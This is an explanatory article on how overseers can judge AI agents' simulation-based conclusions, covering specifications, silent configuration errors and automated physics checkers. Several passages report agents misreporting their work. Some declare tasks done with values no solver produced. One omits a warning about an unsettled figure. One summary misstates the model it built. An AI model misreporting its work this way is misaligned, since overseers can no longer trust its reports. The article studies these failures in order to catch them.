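# Judging an AI model's conclusions when they rest on simulations it set up itself

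## From a question to a reported result: the steps that can fail

A computer simulation is a calculation that imitates the behavior of a system, such as a storm, an epidemic, a market or gas spreading through rock. The method entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War and has since spread to most of the natural and social sciences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Until recently, a trained person prepared each simulation, ran it and wrote up what it meant. AI models now do all of this in response to a request in ordinary language. The model writes the input files, runs the program, reads the output and returns a conclusion, often including a number.

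An AI model that acts through tools in this way is an *agent*, and the program it operates is a *simulator*. The agent's conclusion goes to an *overseer*, which may be a person, another program or a second AI model. The overseer has to accept or reject the conclusion, usually without watching any of the work.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator works out how a modelled system behaves from stated equations, parameters and starting conditions. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, illustrate this with a pendulum. The angle θ of a pendulum of length L obeys the equation

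d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A simple simulator starts the pendulum at rest at its largest angle, θmax, and assumes that the acceleration stays constant for a short interval Δt. The angle at the end of that interval is

θ(Δt) = θmax − ½ (g/L) sin θmax (Δt)²

The simulator takes the new angle and speed as its starting point and repeats the calculation. For a pendulum one metre long, released at 0.5 radians, the first step of a hundredth of a second changes the angle to about 0.49976 radians, and about two hundred steps complete a full swing. Research simulators repeat similar calculations for millions of atoms or grid cells. Some give each simulated person, firm or animal its own rules instead of using an overall equation. Economists and epidemiologists call these agent-based models, where the "agents" are the simulated individuals, not AI agents.

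No step in this procedure involves a real pendulum. Beisbart and Norton distinguish discovery, in which an investigator interferes with a system and watches what happens, from inference, which transforms knowledge that someone already holds. They argue that simulation is entirely inference. It can still teach people something new by working out consequences that nobody had worked out before, but it yields knowledge of the world only to the extent that somebody put such knowledge into the setup.

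Philosophers disagree about how close simulations are to experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wendy Parker's argument that simulations are on a par with ordinary experiments because they run on physical machines, and Ramón Alvarado's more recent proposal to treat them as scientific instruments. The dispute probably matters less to an overseer than it seems to, because an instrument needs calibration before anyone trusts its readings, and nobody has calibrated a setup that an agent just wrote. The practical danger is that simulated output often looks like measurement, because designers tend to model their displays on those of real instruments.

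### The chain, step by step

Seven steps lead to a conclusion: the question, the specification, the configuration, the run, the choice of runs, the reading of the output, and the report.

An agent can go wrong before it runs a simulation, by replacing a broad question with a narrower one that it can run. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether pumping carbon dioxide underground will make nearby faults slip. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) had an agent build and run a simulation with three faults, 30 days of injection and 15 days of monitoring. All 922 contact faces along the faults stayed stuck at each of the nine saved times. The researchers limit the result to conditions in which the faults stay stuck. An agent that gave the regulator this result as the answer would have addressed only the narrower question.

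The *specification* is a written statement of the problem that the simulation should represent, and an overseer can check the setup against it. A specification written in ordinary language leaves gaps. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a formal report on an oil-reservoir model it had just built, then gave a second agent only that report and told it to rebuild the model. The original fluids were compressible, but the report omitted how their density changes with pressure, and the second agent assumed constant density. Both runs completed and looked plausible, but the water sank beneath the oil much faster in the rebuilt model.

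The original agent had never chosen compressible fluids. It had called a function that used them by default, so the choice didn't appear in any log of its assumptions. The *configuration* therefore has to mean everything in force when a run starts: equations, parameters, boundary conditions (what happens at the edges of the modelled region), initial conditions, numerical settings, and the defaults that the agent left alone. Taverniers and colleagues count roughly 275 types of input element and nearly 3,000 attributes in GEOS, the underground-flow simulator they use, which is more than anyone could specify in a request.

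Agents also make mistakes on details that the request specifies. In one of the GEOS problems, the request specified injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then nothing until day 3,650. The agent's input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and had injection continue past day 1,460. If injection lasted to the final day, the simulated rock received between six and twelve times the intended amount. A mass conservation check still passed, because the amount of gas in the rock matched the amount the simulator had injected.

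An attempt to repair a run can cause it to fail. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues saw an agent rewrite a whole input file to remove warnings about scheduled events. The rewrite also removed the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without taking any time steps.

A *selective rerun* means repeating or altering a simulation and choosing which run to report based on the results. Each run may be sound on its own, but the reported one still misleads a reader who does not know how many others there were.

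Reading the output is a separate step because raw output is usually a large file of numbers. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that computes how fast lithium ions spread through a battery electrolyte. One agent simulated the liquid. Another searched the results for the moment when the liquid's density was closest to its average, to use as the starting point for the next stage. In some runs, the second agent misread the format of the first agent's log file and picked the wrong moment without detecting the error.

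The same experiments also include a failure in the reporting step alone. The agents had instructions to extend a simulation if a straight line fitted the ions' movement too poorly (an R² below 0.97). In four runs the fit fell slightly short, and the coordinating agent reported the resulting figure anyway. It warned the user and recommended a longer run in three of these cases, but left out the warning in the fourth, so the user could not tell that the figure was unsettled.

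A more serious reporting failure is *result laundering*, which means presenting an assumption, a guess or an invented figure as if a simulation had established it. In two runs from *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating scientific software, the agent declared the task done and supplied values that no solver had produced.

An overseer can guard against invented figures with *provenance*, the record that links a reported number to its run, configuration and raw output. Provenance makes *recomputation* possible, which means deriving the number again from the raw output or from a fresh run. Without the record, an overseer can't tell from the report alone whether a figure was computed or invented.

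### Verification, validation and the problem in the input file

Engineers have long had two standard checks on simulations. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American engineering society ASME, defines *verification* as assessing the numerical solution against the exact solution of the mathematical model, and *validation* as assessing the result against experimental measurements. For the pendulum, verification means checking whether the time steps are short enough to keep the computed angle close to the equation's true solution. Validation means checking whether a real pendulum, with air resistance and a stiff pivot, swings as the equation predicts.

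Now suppose the request was for a two-metre pendulum and the agent typed one metre. For small swings, the simulator will give a period of about 2.0 seconds instead of the correct 2.8. Shortening the time steps won't change this result, and an experiment with a one-metre pendulum will confirm it. *Sensitivity analysis*, which varies the inputs to see how much the conclusion depends on them, won't reveal the error either. Changing the length by ten percent either way gives periods from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds, so the result looks stable. Timing the actual two-metre pendulum would expose the mistake, but people mostly simulate things they can't conveniently measure.

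Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* that verification and validation both assume the input file states the equations its author intended. They changed one item in the input file of each of five diffusion problems. All five altered files ran to completion and produced a plausible-looking field, but solved the wrong problem. In the paper's main test, 41 to 60 percent of the runnable input files written by language models departed from an expert's version.

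Definitions of verification vary. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it more broadly, as checking how far a model meets its requirements and specifications, so comparing an input file with a written specification would count. The broader definition helps only if somebody has written the specification down. An overseer who hears that an agent's simulation "passed verification" should ask which of the two meanings applies.

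### Benign, loud and silent errors

Configuration mistakes vary widely in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. Park and colleagues sort them into benign, loud and silent errors, and use a single setting to show how one kind gradually becomes the next.

Their example comes from molecular dynamics, which repeatedly computes the forces on every atom and moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step. The step is measured in femtoseconds (fs), or millionths of a billionth of a second. If the request is for 2 fs steps, an agent that sets 1 fs makes a *benign* error, because the simulation needs twice as many steps but the physics is still correct. At 10 fs the simulation crashes at once, which is a *loud* error. At 3 fs it runs without a crash or a warning, but the thermodynamics are wrong. This is a *silent error*, a mistake that lets the run finish and yields plausible but wrong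 output.

The errors that remain in an agent's results tend to be silent, because an agent that gets an error message can correct its input and try again before anyone sees a result. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (November 2026) tested agents that build models of production lines. Apart from attempts that hit a limit, all 30 failures were silent errors. Half of them came from the same mistake. The agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but did not release the operator, so the simulator counted the break as working time and showed the operator busy 94 percent of the time instead of the correct 88 percent.

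Automatic checks seem able to catch some silent errors without anyone inspecting the simulation script, although Park and colleagues hold that only inspection can catch them. In the production-line tests, automatic checks on how the finished models behaved flagged 16 of the 30, but missed the cases in which the agent had misread the specification. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (March 2026) covers 134 test cases in 12 scientific fields and reports that automated mathematical checks cut the rate of silent failures from 42 percent to 1.5 percent. Some of those checks examine the numerical solution rather than the script.

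### What changes when an agent does the work

People make all of these mistakes too. Three things are different with an agent.

An agent can run simulations with little human effort. Taverniers and colleagues' fault simulation went from a written description to a checked result in 10.9 minutes with nobody intervening. Computing time can still be a constraint, since one full electrolyte simulation takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor. But a researcher who needs a week to prepare a simulation will seldom prepare twenty, while an agent can do so without anyone knowing. An overseer can therefore no longer guess how many runs are behind a reported figure.

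An agent given the same prompt also sets up simulations differently from run to run. Park and colleagues ran their electrolyte workflow 30 times, ten for each of three solvents, with other models reviewing the steps. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. When a single agent did everything, 12 of 30 runs contained silent errors. Human teams vary as well. Lie and colleagues cite a carbon-storage comparison among 18 teams in which unreported setup choices affected the results at least as much as the documented ones. But those differences were between teams that could each explain their choices, whereas a single agent can vary on the same request, so one correct run is only weak evidence that the next will be correct.

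Finally, the system that sets up the simulation also runs it and explains the result. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no background in the field who used AI assistants to model the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, on copper. One assistant left out the term that slows growth as the surface fills up and made further errors in the same formulas, so the simulated surface filled about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, it defended the results with a plausible-sounding argument about the relative speeds of reaction and transport. In another case, a gas velocity of 14.6 metres per second, instead of the correct 3.45, went uncorrected through 13 further prompts.

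This is one case study with one novice, so it cannot show how often this happens. *OSWorld-Science* reports two similar runs, in which a check or the screen itself showed an error but the agent concluded that its setup was correct. As a precaution, Chiang and He set a numerical test before each stage of the work, based on hand calculations, conservation balances or published values. They never accepted the assistant's explanation as evidence that the model had passed.

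## Writing down what the simulation is meant to represent

The tests that Chiang and He ran before each stage need a defined problem, which a request in ordinary language rarely provides. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked a language model for a simulation of a cube under compression, without giving a size, material or load. The model immediately returned a 193-line script for a 10-millimetre cube of perfectly elastic steel, compressed by half a millimetre with its base fixed. The stress at that compression would be about 10,000 megapascals, roughly forty times what ordinary structural steel can take before it deforms permanently, but nothing in an elastic calculation stops the script from running.

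When a separate agent had to define the problem first, it asked the user seven questions, including whether the base of the cube could spread sideways. The stress is the same throughout the cube if the base can spread, but concentrates near the edges of the base if it is fixed. Both cases are physically possible, so no check on the finished run could show which one the user wanted.

### A default that no log recorded

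Lie and colleagues studied how an agent makes such choices and how some of them go unnoticed by it. Their agent, JutulGPT, operates JutulDarcy, a simulator of flow through porous rock, in a loop. It first interprets the request and lists the choices the request leaves open. For each one, it either asks the user or decides for itself and records the decision in a log of assumptions. It then looks up documentation and writes code. Finally, it runs the setup to validate it and revises the code if the simulator reports an error. The loop ends when a run completes and no listed choice is still open.

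A completed JutulDarcy run is a fairly strong test, because the simulator doesn't finish unless it has conserved mass within a set tolerance and its equations have converged. But a run can pass this test even if the equations in the code aren't the ones the user wanted.

The user asked for a simulation of an oil reservoir one kilometre square and 50 metres thick, with four wells injecting water and three producing oil. The user also told the agent to consult them on important decisions and to state all its assumptions. The agent asked about porosity, viscosity, density, starting conditions and the wells, and proposed defaults with a short justification. The user rejected one default, uniform porosity.

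The fluids in this model were compressible only because that was the default setting, and none of the agent's questions concerned compressibility. The stated densities applied at the surface, at 1 bar, but the reservoir was at nearly 90 bar. That pressure compressed the oil and brought its density closer to the water's, so the water tended to sink less than in the version rebuilt with constant densities.

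Reading the code would not have helped much more than reading the log. The rebuilt model sets the compressibility to zero in two lines, while the original has no line about it.

Besides the formal report, the agent wrote two other descriptions of its model, and Lie and colleagues gave each to a fresh agent. The most detailed was a set of instructions for reproducing the simulation exactly, including the seed for the random number generator. The rebuilt model matched the original in its geometry, wells and injection schedule, but it drew the random numbers in a different order, so individual cells got different permeabilities. The agent given the shortest description, a paragraph in the style of a journal article, put the wells in different positions and built a differently shaped dome of rock. The request set the amount of injected water at one pore volume, the total space between the grains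 of rock, so the new shape also changed how much water went in.

In that short paragraph, the agent also wrote that the fluids had constant densities, although it had built the compressible model. An overseer who relied on the agent's summary would have read a false statement about the run.

All three rebuilt models ran to completion and looked plausible. The experiment used one reservoir and one rebuild per description, so it can't show how often defaults cause trouble. Lie and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to defaults, and either log each item or ask the user to confirm it. Their agent does not do this yet. Nobody would confirm the thousands of attributes in a simulator like GEOS one by one, so a more practical version might read the values back from the assembled model, as Lei and colleagues do for properties such as the type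 of mesh element, and ask the user only about those that affect the reported quantity.

### What to write down

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation task into nine parts: the objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, requested outputs, and software-specific settings. An overseer also needs a unit and a source for each parameter, so that somebody can look it up, and a large model may need a separate register for these. The specification should list every default in force and the simulator's version, since Taverniers and colleagues note that the GEOS input format changes between releases. It should also state, before the first run, what result would count against the expected answer, so that the agent can't choose a criterion to suit the result.

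Suppose someone asks how long a 20-millimetre steel plate takes to heat through when its front face is at 100 °C. A usable specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the plate heat through within 15 seconds? | User |
| Equation | ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², through the thickness only, with no internal heat source | Agent proposed, user approved |
| Geometry | 20 mm thick, and wide enough to ignore the edges | User |
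| Material | Carbon steel: conductivity 50 W/(m·K), density 7,850 kg/m³, specific heat 480 J/(kg·K), which gives α = 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s | User chose the steel, values from a named handbook |
| Initial condition | 20 °C throughout | User |
| Front face | 100 °C from the start | User |
| Back face | Perfectly insulated | Simulator default, user confirmed |
| Other defaults in force | Material properties do not change with temperature | Simulator default, user confirmed |
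| Numerical settings | 40 cells, time steps of 0.01 s | Agent |
| Reported quantity | Time at which the back face first reaches 60 °C, in seconds | User |
| Counts against the expected answer | A time above 15 s, or a back face that never reaches 60 °C | User |

With these entries, the answer is 11.4 seconds. If the plate is stainless steel, which conducts heat less well, the time rises to about 38 seconds. If a cooling block keeps the back face at 20 °C, that face never reaches 60 °C. All three setups fit the original request. Leaving the back face open to still air instead of insulating it changes the answer by only a few hundredths of a second. The user therefore needs to specify the type of steel and whether the back face is cooled, but can ignore heat loss to still air.

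The entry for the back face is the easiest to miss, because most finite-element programs treat a face with no stated condition as perfectly insulated. An agent can therefore apply this boundary condition without writing anything.

### Who should write it

The person with the question can write the whole specification. The document then can't inherit the agent's misreading of the request, but writing it takes expertise and time, and people leave gaps too. Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations*, describe how the problem for the 18-team carbon-storage comparison was prepared. The organizers tried out early drafts on four likely participants, invited corrections, published the final description as a paper, supplied sample input files and held workshops before the deadline. They also had the teams fill in questionnaires about their methods and any departures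 from the description. Even with these steps, unreported choices affected the results.

A second option is for the agent to draft the specification and a person to approve it. In *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan with thirteen sections, which the user can correct before the agent writes any code. The agent asks only about choices that matter to the result, such as the main masses and dimensions. It fills in minor choices and marks them "inferred" so the user can check them. This saves the user from hundreds of questions, but it depends on the agent correctly classifying choices as minor. It also would not have caught the compressible fluids, because an agent can't mark a default it hasn't detected.

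When the user reviews the specification also matters. *Simthesizer* (2026) builds simulators of the computer systems that serve language models. Its agent prompts the user for missing parameters as it works, but the user reviews the specification only at the end. By then the user may have seen a result and grown attached to it.

Somasekharan and colleagues measured how well models notice missing details. They took well-defined problems, removed details that a responsible assistant should ask about, and let five models question a simulated user before writing a final specification. GPT-5.2 did best but resolved only 52.7 percent of these cases by asking. No model reached 30 percent in fluid mechanics. Missing numerical and solver settings were among the hardest gaps, and simulators usually fill these with defaults. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.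 The scores are approximate because a language model did the grading, and it agreed with a human expert on whether the conversation had settled the problem in only 71 percent of cases.

One of their test cases resembles the heated plate. The request was for steady heat conduction in a slab, with no change over time, but it gave the equation for temperatures that change. The model asked for the length of the slab and the temperature at each end, and the simulated user told it each time to make a reasonable assumption. The model then dropped the time term from the equation and chose a one-metre slab with ends at 100 °C and 25 °C. The resulting specification is coherent, but the model never told the user that the request was contradictory.

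Lei and colleagues give some evidence on what a reviewer adds. Over 18 runs on six engineering problems, their agent submitted its work for review 134 times. The reviewer, a more capable language model standing in for an engineer, approved the work about 80 percent of the time and made 27 corrections, all about what the engineer wanted, such as the direction of a load, rather than about the software. It also missed an error, a stress with the wrong sign. A busy person might approve more and catch less.

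The agent can also extract the specification on its own. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system that simulates how grains grow in materials, a single call to a language model turns the request into a complete plan, including the physics, boundary conditions and solver strategy. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* adds a second agent, which validates the first one's six-part specification before a third agent runs it. Automatic format checks are useful, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) warns that a specification can pass them all and still misrepresent the system, and has a person review it before the run. Without that review, the agent may later "repair" a correct input file to match a wrong specification.

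For a conclusion that matters, it is probably best to split the writing between the person and the agent. The person writes the question, the quantity to be reported and the result that would count against the expected answer, since these depend most on what the person wants. The agent drafts the rest and lists the defaults, and the person approves the draft before any simulation runs.

### Different drafts of the same epidemic

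A single draft doesn't show how many others the same request would have allowed. In *EpidemIQs*, Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that takes a question about an epidemic, chooses a model, simulates it and writes a paper. They ran each of five questions 20 times and judged 79 percent of the trials successful. One question was what share of a population to vaccinate to stop an epidemic, first choosing people at random and then choosing only those with exactly ten contacts. Each case of the disease infects four others, and people in the population have three contacts on average.

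In some trials the agents used an SIR model, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. In others they used an SIRV model, which adds a group for vaccinated people. The contact networks also differed. Samaei and colleagues consider these variations valid, and either model can answer the question, but the choice of model changes what the output means. In the SIR version, the "recovered" group included vaccinated people, and an agent sometimes counted the whole group as past infections. Random vaccination has to cover 75 percent of the population, so this mistake would make an outbreak that died out at once look as if it had infected at least three quarters of people. A specification that defined the reported quantity as "people ever infected, excluding the vaccinated" would have made the mistake easy to spot.

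Some drafts wrongly assumed that the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when contacts form at random. With an average of three contacts, only about 0.08 percent of people would have exactly ten, far too few to test the second strategy. The assumption also contradicts the question, because each case in such a population would infect at most three others. The team of agents caught the problem by setting up two networks and comparing them. A single agent with the same tools kept the Poisson assumption, never found the threshold, and wrongly concluded that vaccinating well-connected people could not stop the disease.

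To use this variation, an overseer can have several agents draft the specification independently and then compare the drafts line by line. Lie and colleagues similarly suggest using the differences between rebuilt models to audit a description. Where the drafts differ, the request left a choice open, and the person can settle it. The overseer learns less from agreement, because drafts from the same model can share a default or a mistake.

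A hand calculation gives a more independent check, and here it disagrees with the published answer. Samaei and colleagues put the threshold for vaccinating people with ten contacts at 11.25 percent of the population. If k is a person's number of contacts, the disease reaches people in proportion to k, and each can infect k − 1 others. The average case therefore infects ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩ people, where angle brackets mean a population average. This ratio is 4 and ⟨k⟩ is 3, so ⟨k(k − 1)⟩ is 12. Vaccinating a share v of the population, all with ten contacts, subtracts 90v from the 12. The epidemic dies out when (12 − 90v)/3 falls below 1, so the threshold is 10 percent. The published figure results from also subtracting the vaccinated people's contacts from the 3, as if the rest of the population had no contact with them.

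## Checking a physics setup against the intended equations

Once a specification exists, a person can check a short input file against it, but a long one takes hours. An agent that misread the request may well misread it again when it checks its own work. For some simulators, the input file lists the governing equation term by term, so an ordinary program can work out which problem the file describes and compare it with the specification without running the simulation.

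Song and colleagues wrote such a program for MOOSE, an open-source simulator that engineers use for heat flow, deformation, flow through rock and combinations of these. They used it to measure how often language models set up the wrong problem.

### Reading the equation off the input file

One of their test requests describes a substance with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s spreading through a square one metre wide. The left edge stays at zero concentration. The substance enters through the right edge at 1 mole per square metre per second, and nothing crosses the top or bottom. The square starts empty, and the simulation covers two seconds. The concentration c obeys

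∂c/∂t = ∇·(0.1 ∇c)

MOOSE solves an equivalent version called the weak form. To obtain it, one multiplies the equation by an arbitrary weighting function ψ (zero wherever the concentration is fixed), integrates over the square, and integrates the diffusion term by parts:

∫ ψ ∂c/∂t dA + ∫ ∇ψ · 0.1 ∇c dA − ∫ ψ · 1 ds = 0

The last integral runs along the right edge only. MOOSE solves for the concentration that makes the sum zero for every ψ it uses. Each integral comes from one named object in the input file. Objects that act inside the square are called kernels, and the others act on its edges.

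| In the input file | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| TimeDerivative kernel | ∫ ψ ∂c/∂t dA |
| MatDiffusion kernel, diffusivity 0.1 | ∫ ∇ψ · 0.1 ∇c dA |
| NeumannBC on the right edge, value 1 | −∫ ψ · 1 ds, an inflow of 1 |
| DirichletBC on the left edge, value 0 | Fixes c at 0 there |
| No entry for the top and bottom | No flow through these edges |

Suppose an agent gives the right edge a DirichletBC with the value 1, which fixes the concentration there at 1, when the request was for an inflow of 1. The file is still valid and runs to the end, and the concentration rises smoothly from left to right, as it should. With the correct condition, however, the concentration at the right edge reaches about 5.0 moles per cubic metre after two seconds. Comparing the file with the specification reveals the mistake immediately, because they have different types of condition on the right edge.

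A different mistake produces almost the same wrong number. MOOSE also has a Diffusion kernel with no coefficient, which amounts to a diffusivity of 1. An agent that picks this kernel and gets everything else right will find a concentration of 0.99 at the right edge. An overseer who compared only this figure across two agents' runs could take the agreement between 1.00 and 0.99 as confirmation, although the agents had solved two different wrong problems.

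The last row of the table is the hardest for a human reviewer, because the correct file has no line for the condition being checked. The five altered diffusion problems that Song and colleagues built all have a round hole in the middle, and nothing should pass through its wall, so a correct file doesn't mention a condition there. One of the altered files adds a condition that absorbs whatever reaches the wall. A reviewer reading line by line would have to know that the extra line shouldn't be there.

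The checking program converts the file and the specification into lists of the same form. Each list gives the terms with their coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem changes over time, the size of the region, and the time span. The program then compares the lists without using a language model and marks each item satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers have to agree to one part in a million. If the file contains an object the program doesn't recognize, or takes a coefficient from a table of values, the item stays unresolved and the file can't pass.

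### How often models set up the wrong problem

Song and colleagues' benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests from seven areas of physics, and nearly half concern heat conduction. The simplest is for the concentration across a thin membrane. The largest describes three chemicals reacting in sequence along a tube and needs ten terms. The requests use the language of the field and never name MOOSE objects. The researchers prepared an expert input file as the reference for each request.

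| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Violated the reference | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Given the request only* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| *After writing its own specification* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

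The remaining files had only unresolved items. The files counted as "ran" include some that started solving and failed later. Among files from the first three models that ran to completion, 39 to 56 percent violated the reference.

The prompt required these three models to copy every stated coefficient exactly and never substitute 1.0 or a default. Wrong coefficients were still the most common violation, appearing in 104 of the 180 faulty files. Wrong boundary conditions appeared in 83. Only seven files had the right physics but the wrong region or time span.

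In the later tests, in November 2026, each model first extracted a specification from the request and then wrote the input file from it. An automatic layer also corrected parameter names and added solver tolerances. With this help, 20 more of GPT-5.4's files ran, but the share with wrong physics barely changed. Writing down its reading of the request evidently doesn't keep a model from getting the physics wrong. The choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of wrong physics was less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. But even GPT-6.1 Terra produced a file that ran and passed every check for only about a third of the requests.

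The models wrote each file in a single attempt. They could not run MOOSE, look up its documentation or revise a draft, and the OpenAI models had their reasoning switched off. A working agent normally does all of these things, so an overseer can't use these first-draft percentages to judge how often such an agent's final setup is wrong. More thought or a look at the manual would probably remove some of the errors, but revising a file only when the simulator reports an error would leave most of them in place.

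A violated item doesn't necessarily change the answer. To find out how often it does, Song and colleagues ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the computed fields with the reference solutions. Of these 294 files, 120 finished and covered the same region and time span as the reference. Sixty-three of those had a violation, and 56 of the 63 gave an answer more than 1 percent off. Another 48 passed every check, and six of them were more than 1 percent off.

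Files with a violation mostly had very large errors. Their median error was 1.93, compared with 0.000037 for files that passed. On the scale Song and colleagues used, a field of zeros has an error of 1, and the correct field with its sign reversed has an error of 2.

The check caught 56 of the 62 answers that were more than 1 percent off, and wrongly flagged seven of the 49 that were close. In one of those seven cases, the model had rewritten a stretched elastic bar as a mathematically equivalent diffusion problem. Some violations can't affect the result. For example, the membrane request gives no diffusivity, and the steady concentration across a uniform membrane doesn't depend on it, so a file could use a different value from the reference and still give the right answer.

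### What the checker can and cannot see

These figures depend on the checking program, so Song and colleagues tested it on altered copies of the expert files. They made 962 rewrites that don't change the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one diffusion term into two that add up to the same coefficient. The program's verdict stayed the same every time. A simple comparison of objects and values would have wrongly flagged 742 of the rewrites.

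They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The program flagged 1,286 of these, could not resolve or reconstruct the other 27, and accepted none. When the researchers ran a sample in MOOSE, all 77 rewritten files gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful changes gave a different one.

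This is good evidence that the program responds to physics rather than wording, at least for the kinds of change its developers thought of. The comparison with solved fields matters more to an overseer because it used files that models had written.

The program doesn't check the mesh, the grid of cells on which MOOSE computes the solution. Two files passed every check, but their results were still off by about 100 percent. Both described the right equations, but the chemical in them reacts within a layer only about 0.3 millimetres thick, and the cells were several times wider than that. The reference files had the same problem, so their results weren't reliable either. The program also can't check whether the solver converged, which requires tests on the finished run.

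Comparing the list of terms and boundary conditions with the intended equations doesn't check the coordinate system. Suppose a pipe's wall runs from a radius of 10 millimetres to 20, with the inside at 100 °C and the outside at 0 °C. The temperature halfway through the wall is 41.5 °C. If the agent sets up a flat wall of the same thickness, it gets 50 °C, even though the terms and boundary conditions are the same.

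The comparison is too strict in other respects. A file with different units or mirrored geometry counts as a violation even if it describes the same problem.

The most serious blind spot is an error in the reference, because a correct file would then look wrong. In MooseBench itself, Song and colleagues found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign, spread across 34 of the 220 expert files. MOOSE treats a positive reaction coefficient as consumption, so reversing the sign makes a substance grow when it should decay. They corrected the files before computing the published results. Specialists had prepared these files with care, yet about 15 percent contained a silent error, so an overseer's own reference file could easily contain one too.

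### When a repair makes a correct file wrong

Outside a benchmark there is usually no expert file, so the program can only compare the agent's input file with a specification, which the agent often wrote too. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the agent uses the result of that comparison to repair its file.

Seven models each extracted a specification from the request and wrote an input file. Each model then revised its file once with each of three kinds of feedback, starting from the same draft each time: a plain instruction to check the file against the request and the specification, the simulator's log, or the checking program's report, which listed every difference between the file and the model's own specification. The researchers scored the results against the expert reference on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to serious errors.

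GPT-5.4's files scored 0.811 before any repair. They scored 0.815 after the model checked its own work and 0.778 after it followed the program's report. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna also did worse with the report than with a self-check. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B did better with the report, and the other two models showed no clear difference. The simulator's log made little difference to any of the OpenAI models' scores.

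These effects are small, never more than 0.05. For GPT-5.4, 54 files scored lower after the report than before it. In 30 of these, the report listed a mismatch with the model's specification, and the model fixed the mismatch but introduced new errors relative to the expert reference. This happened only twice with the self-check, which used the same flawed specifications.

In the diffusion problem, suppose the model's specification fixes the concentration at the right edge at 1, but its input file correctly sets an inflow of 1 there. The report will list a fixed concentration as expected and an inflow as found, and the model then replaces the correct condition with the wrong one. The report is accurate, because the file and the specification do disagree, but the comparison can't show which is right.

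After the report, 143 of GPT-5.4's files ran, compared with 138 after the self-check, so anyone judging by completed runs would have preferred the harmful feedback.

To confirm that errors in the extracted specifications were the cause, Song and colleagues corrected them for the three models that the report had hurt. As they fixed a third, two thirds and then all of the errors they could correct, GPT-5.4's score with the report rose from 0.778 to 0.818, 0.843 and 0.864. With the same corrected specifications, its score with the self-check rose only from 0.815 to 0.826. The other two models followed the same pattern. A correct specification therefore helps much more, and a wrong one does more damage, when a program does the comparing.

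GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate specifications of the seven models, but it was still among those that the report hurt most.

An overseer should probably treat each mismatch as a possible error in either document, and settle it from the original request before the agent edits anything. This is often quick. For example, one report on GPT-5.4's work listed an expected diffusion coefficient of 30 and an actual value of 1, so a person only needs to look for the 30 in the request. The same report separated the confirmed mismatches from a boundary condition that the program didn't recognize. This separation is worth keeping, because an agent that receives everything in a single list may "fix" items that were never wrong.

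### Simulators that hide their equations

Song and colleagues expect the same method to work for several other simulators in which the equations are written out explicitly, including FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy. It doesn't directly apply to OpenFOAM, one of the most widely used programs for fluid flow, because OpenFOAM's input files don't list the terms of the equations.

Particle physics has a similar difficulty. Diefenbacher, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations*, tested a language model on MadGraph, which simulates particle collisions. One question concerns a W boson that decays into a lepton (such as an electron) and a neutrino. A user can write this process in two ways that look equivalent, but the first gives a rate of 6.79 picobarns and the second 7.67. The rates differ because MadGraph applies its default limits on which leptons to count only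 in the first form. In the second, the lepton is treated as a decay product, and MadGraph doesn't apply the limits to decay products unless the user switches this on. That rule is buried in the source code, so a program that read only the input file would miss it.

The model, Qwen3.6-27B, explained this correctly in none of ten attempts. With specialized agents that had studied MadGraph's source code, it succeeded in five. It never answered the hardest of the five test questions correctly, with or without the agents. Qwen3.6-27B is fairly small, and Diefenbacher and colleagues expect a stronger model to do better.

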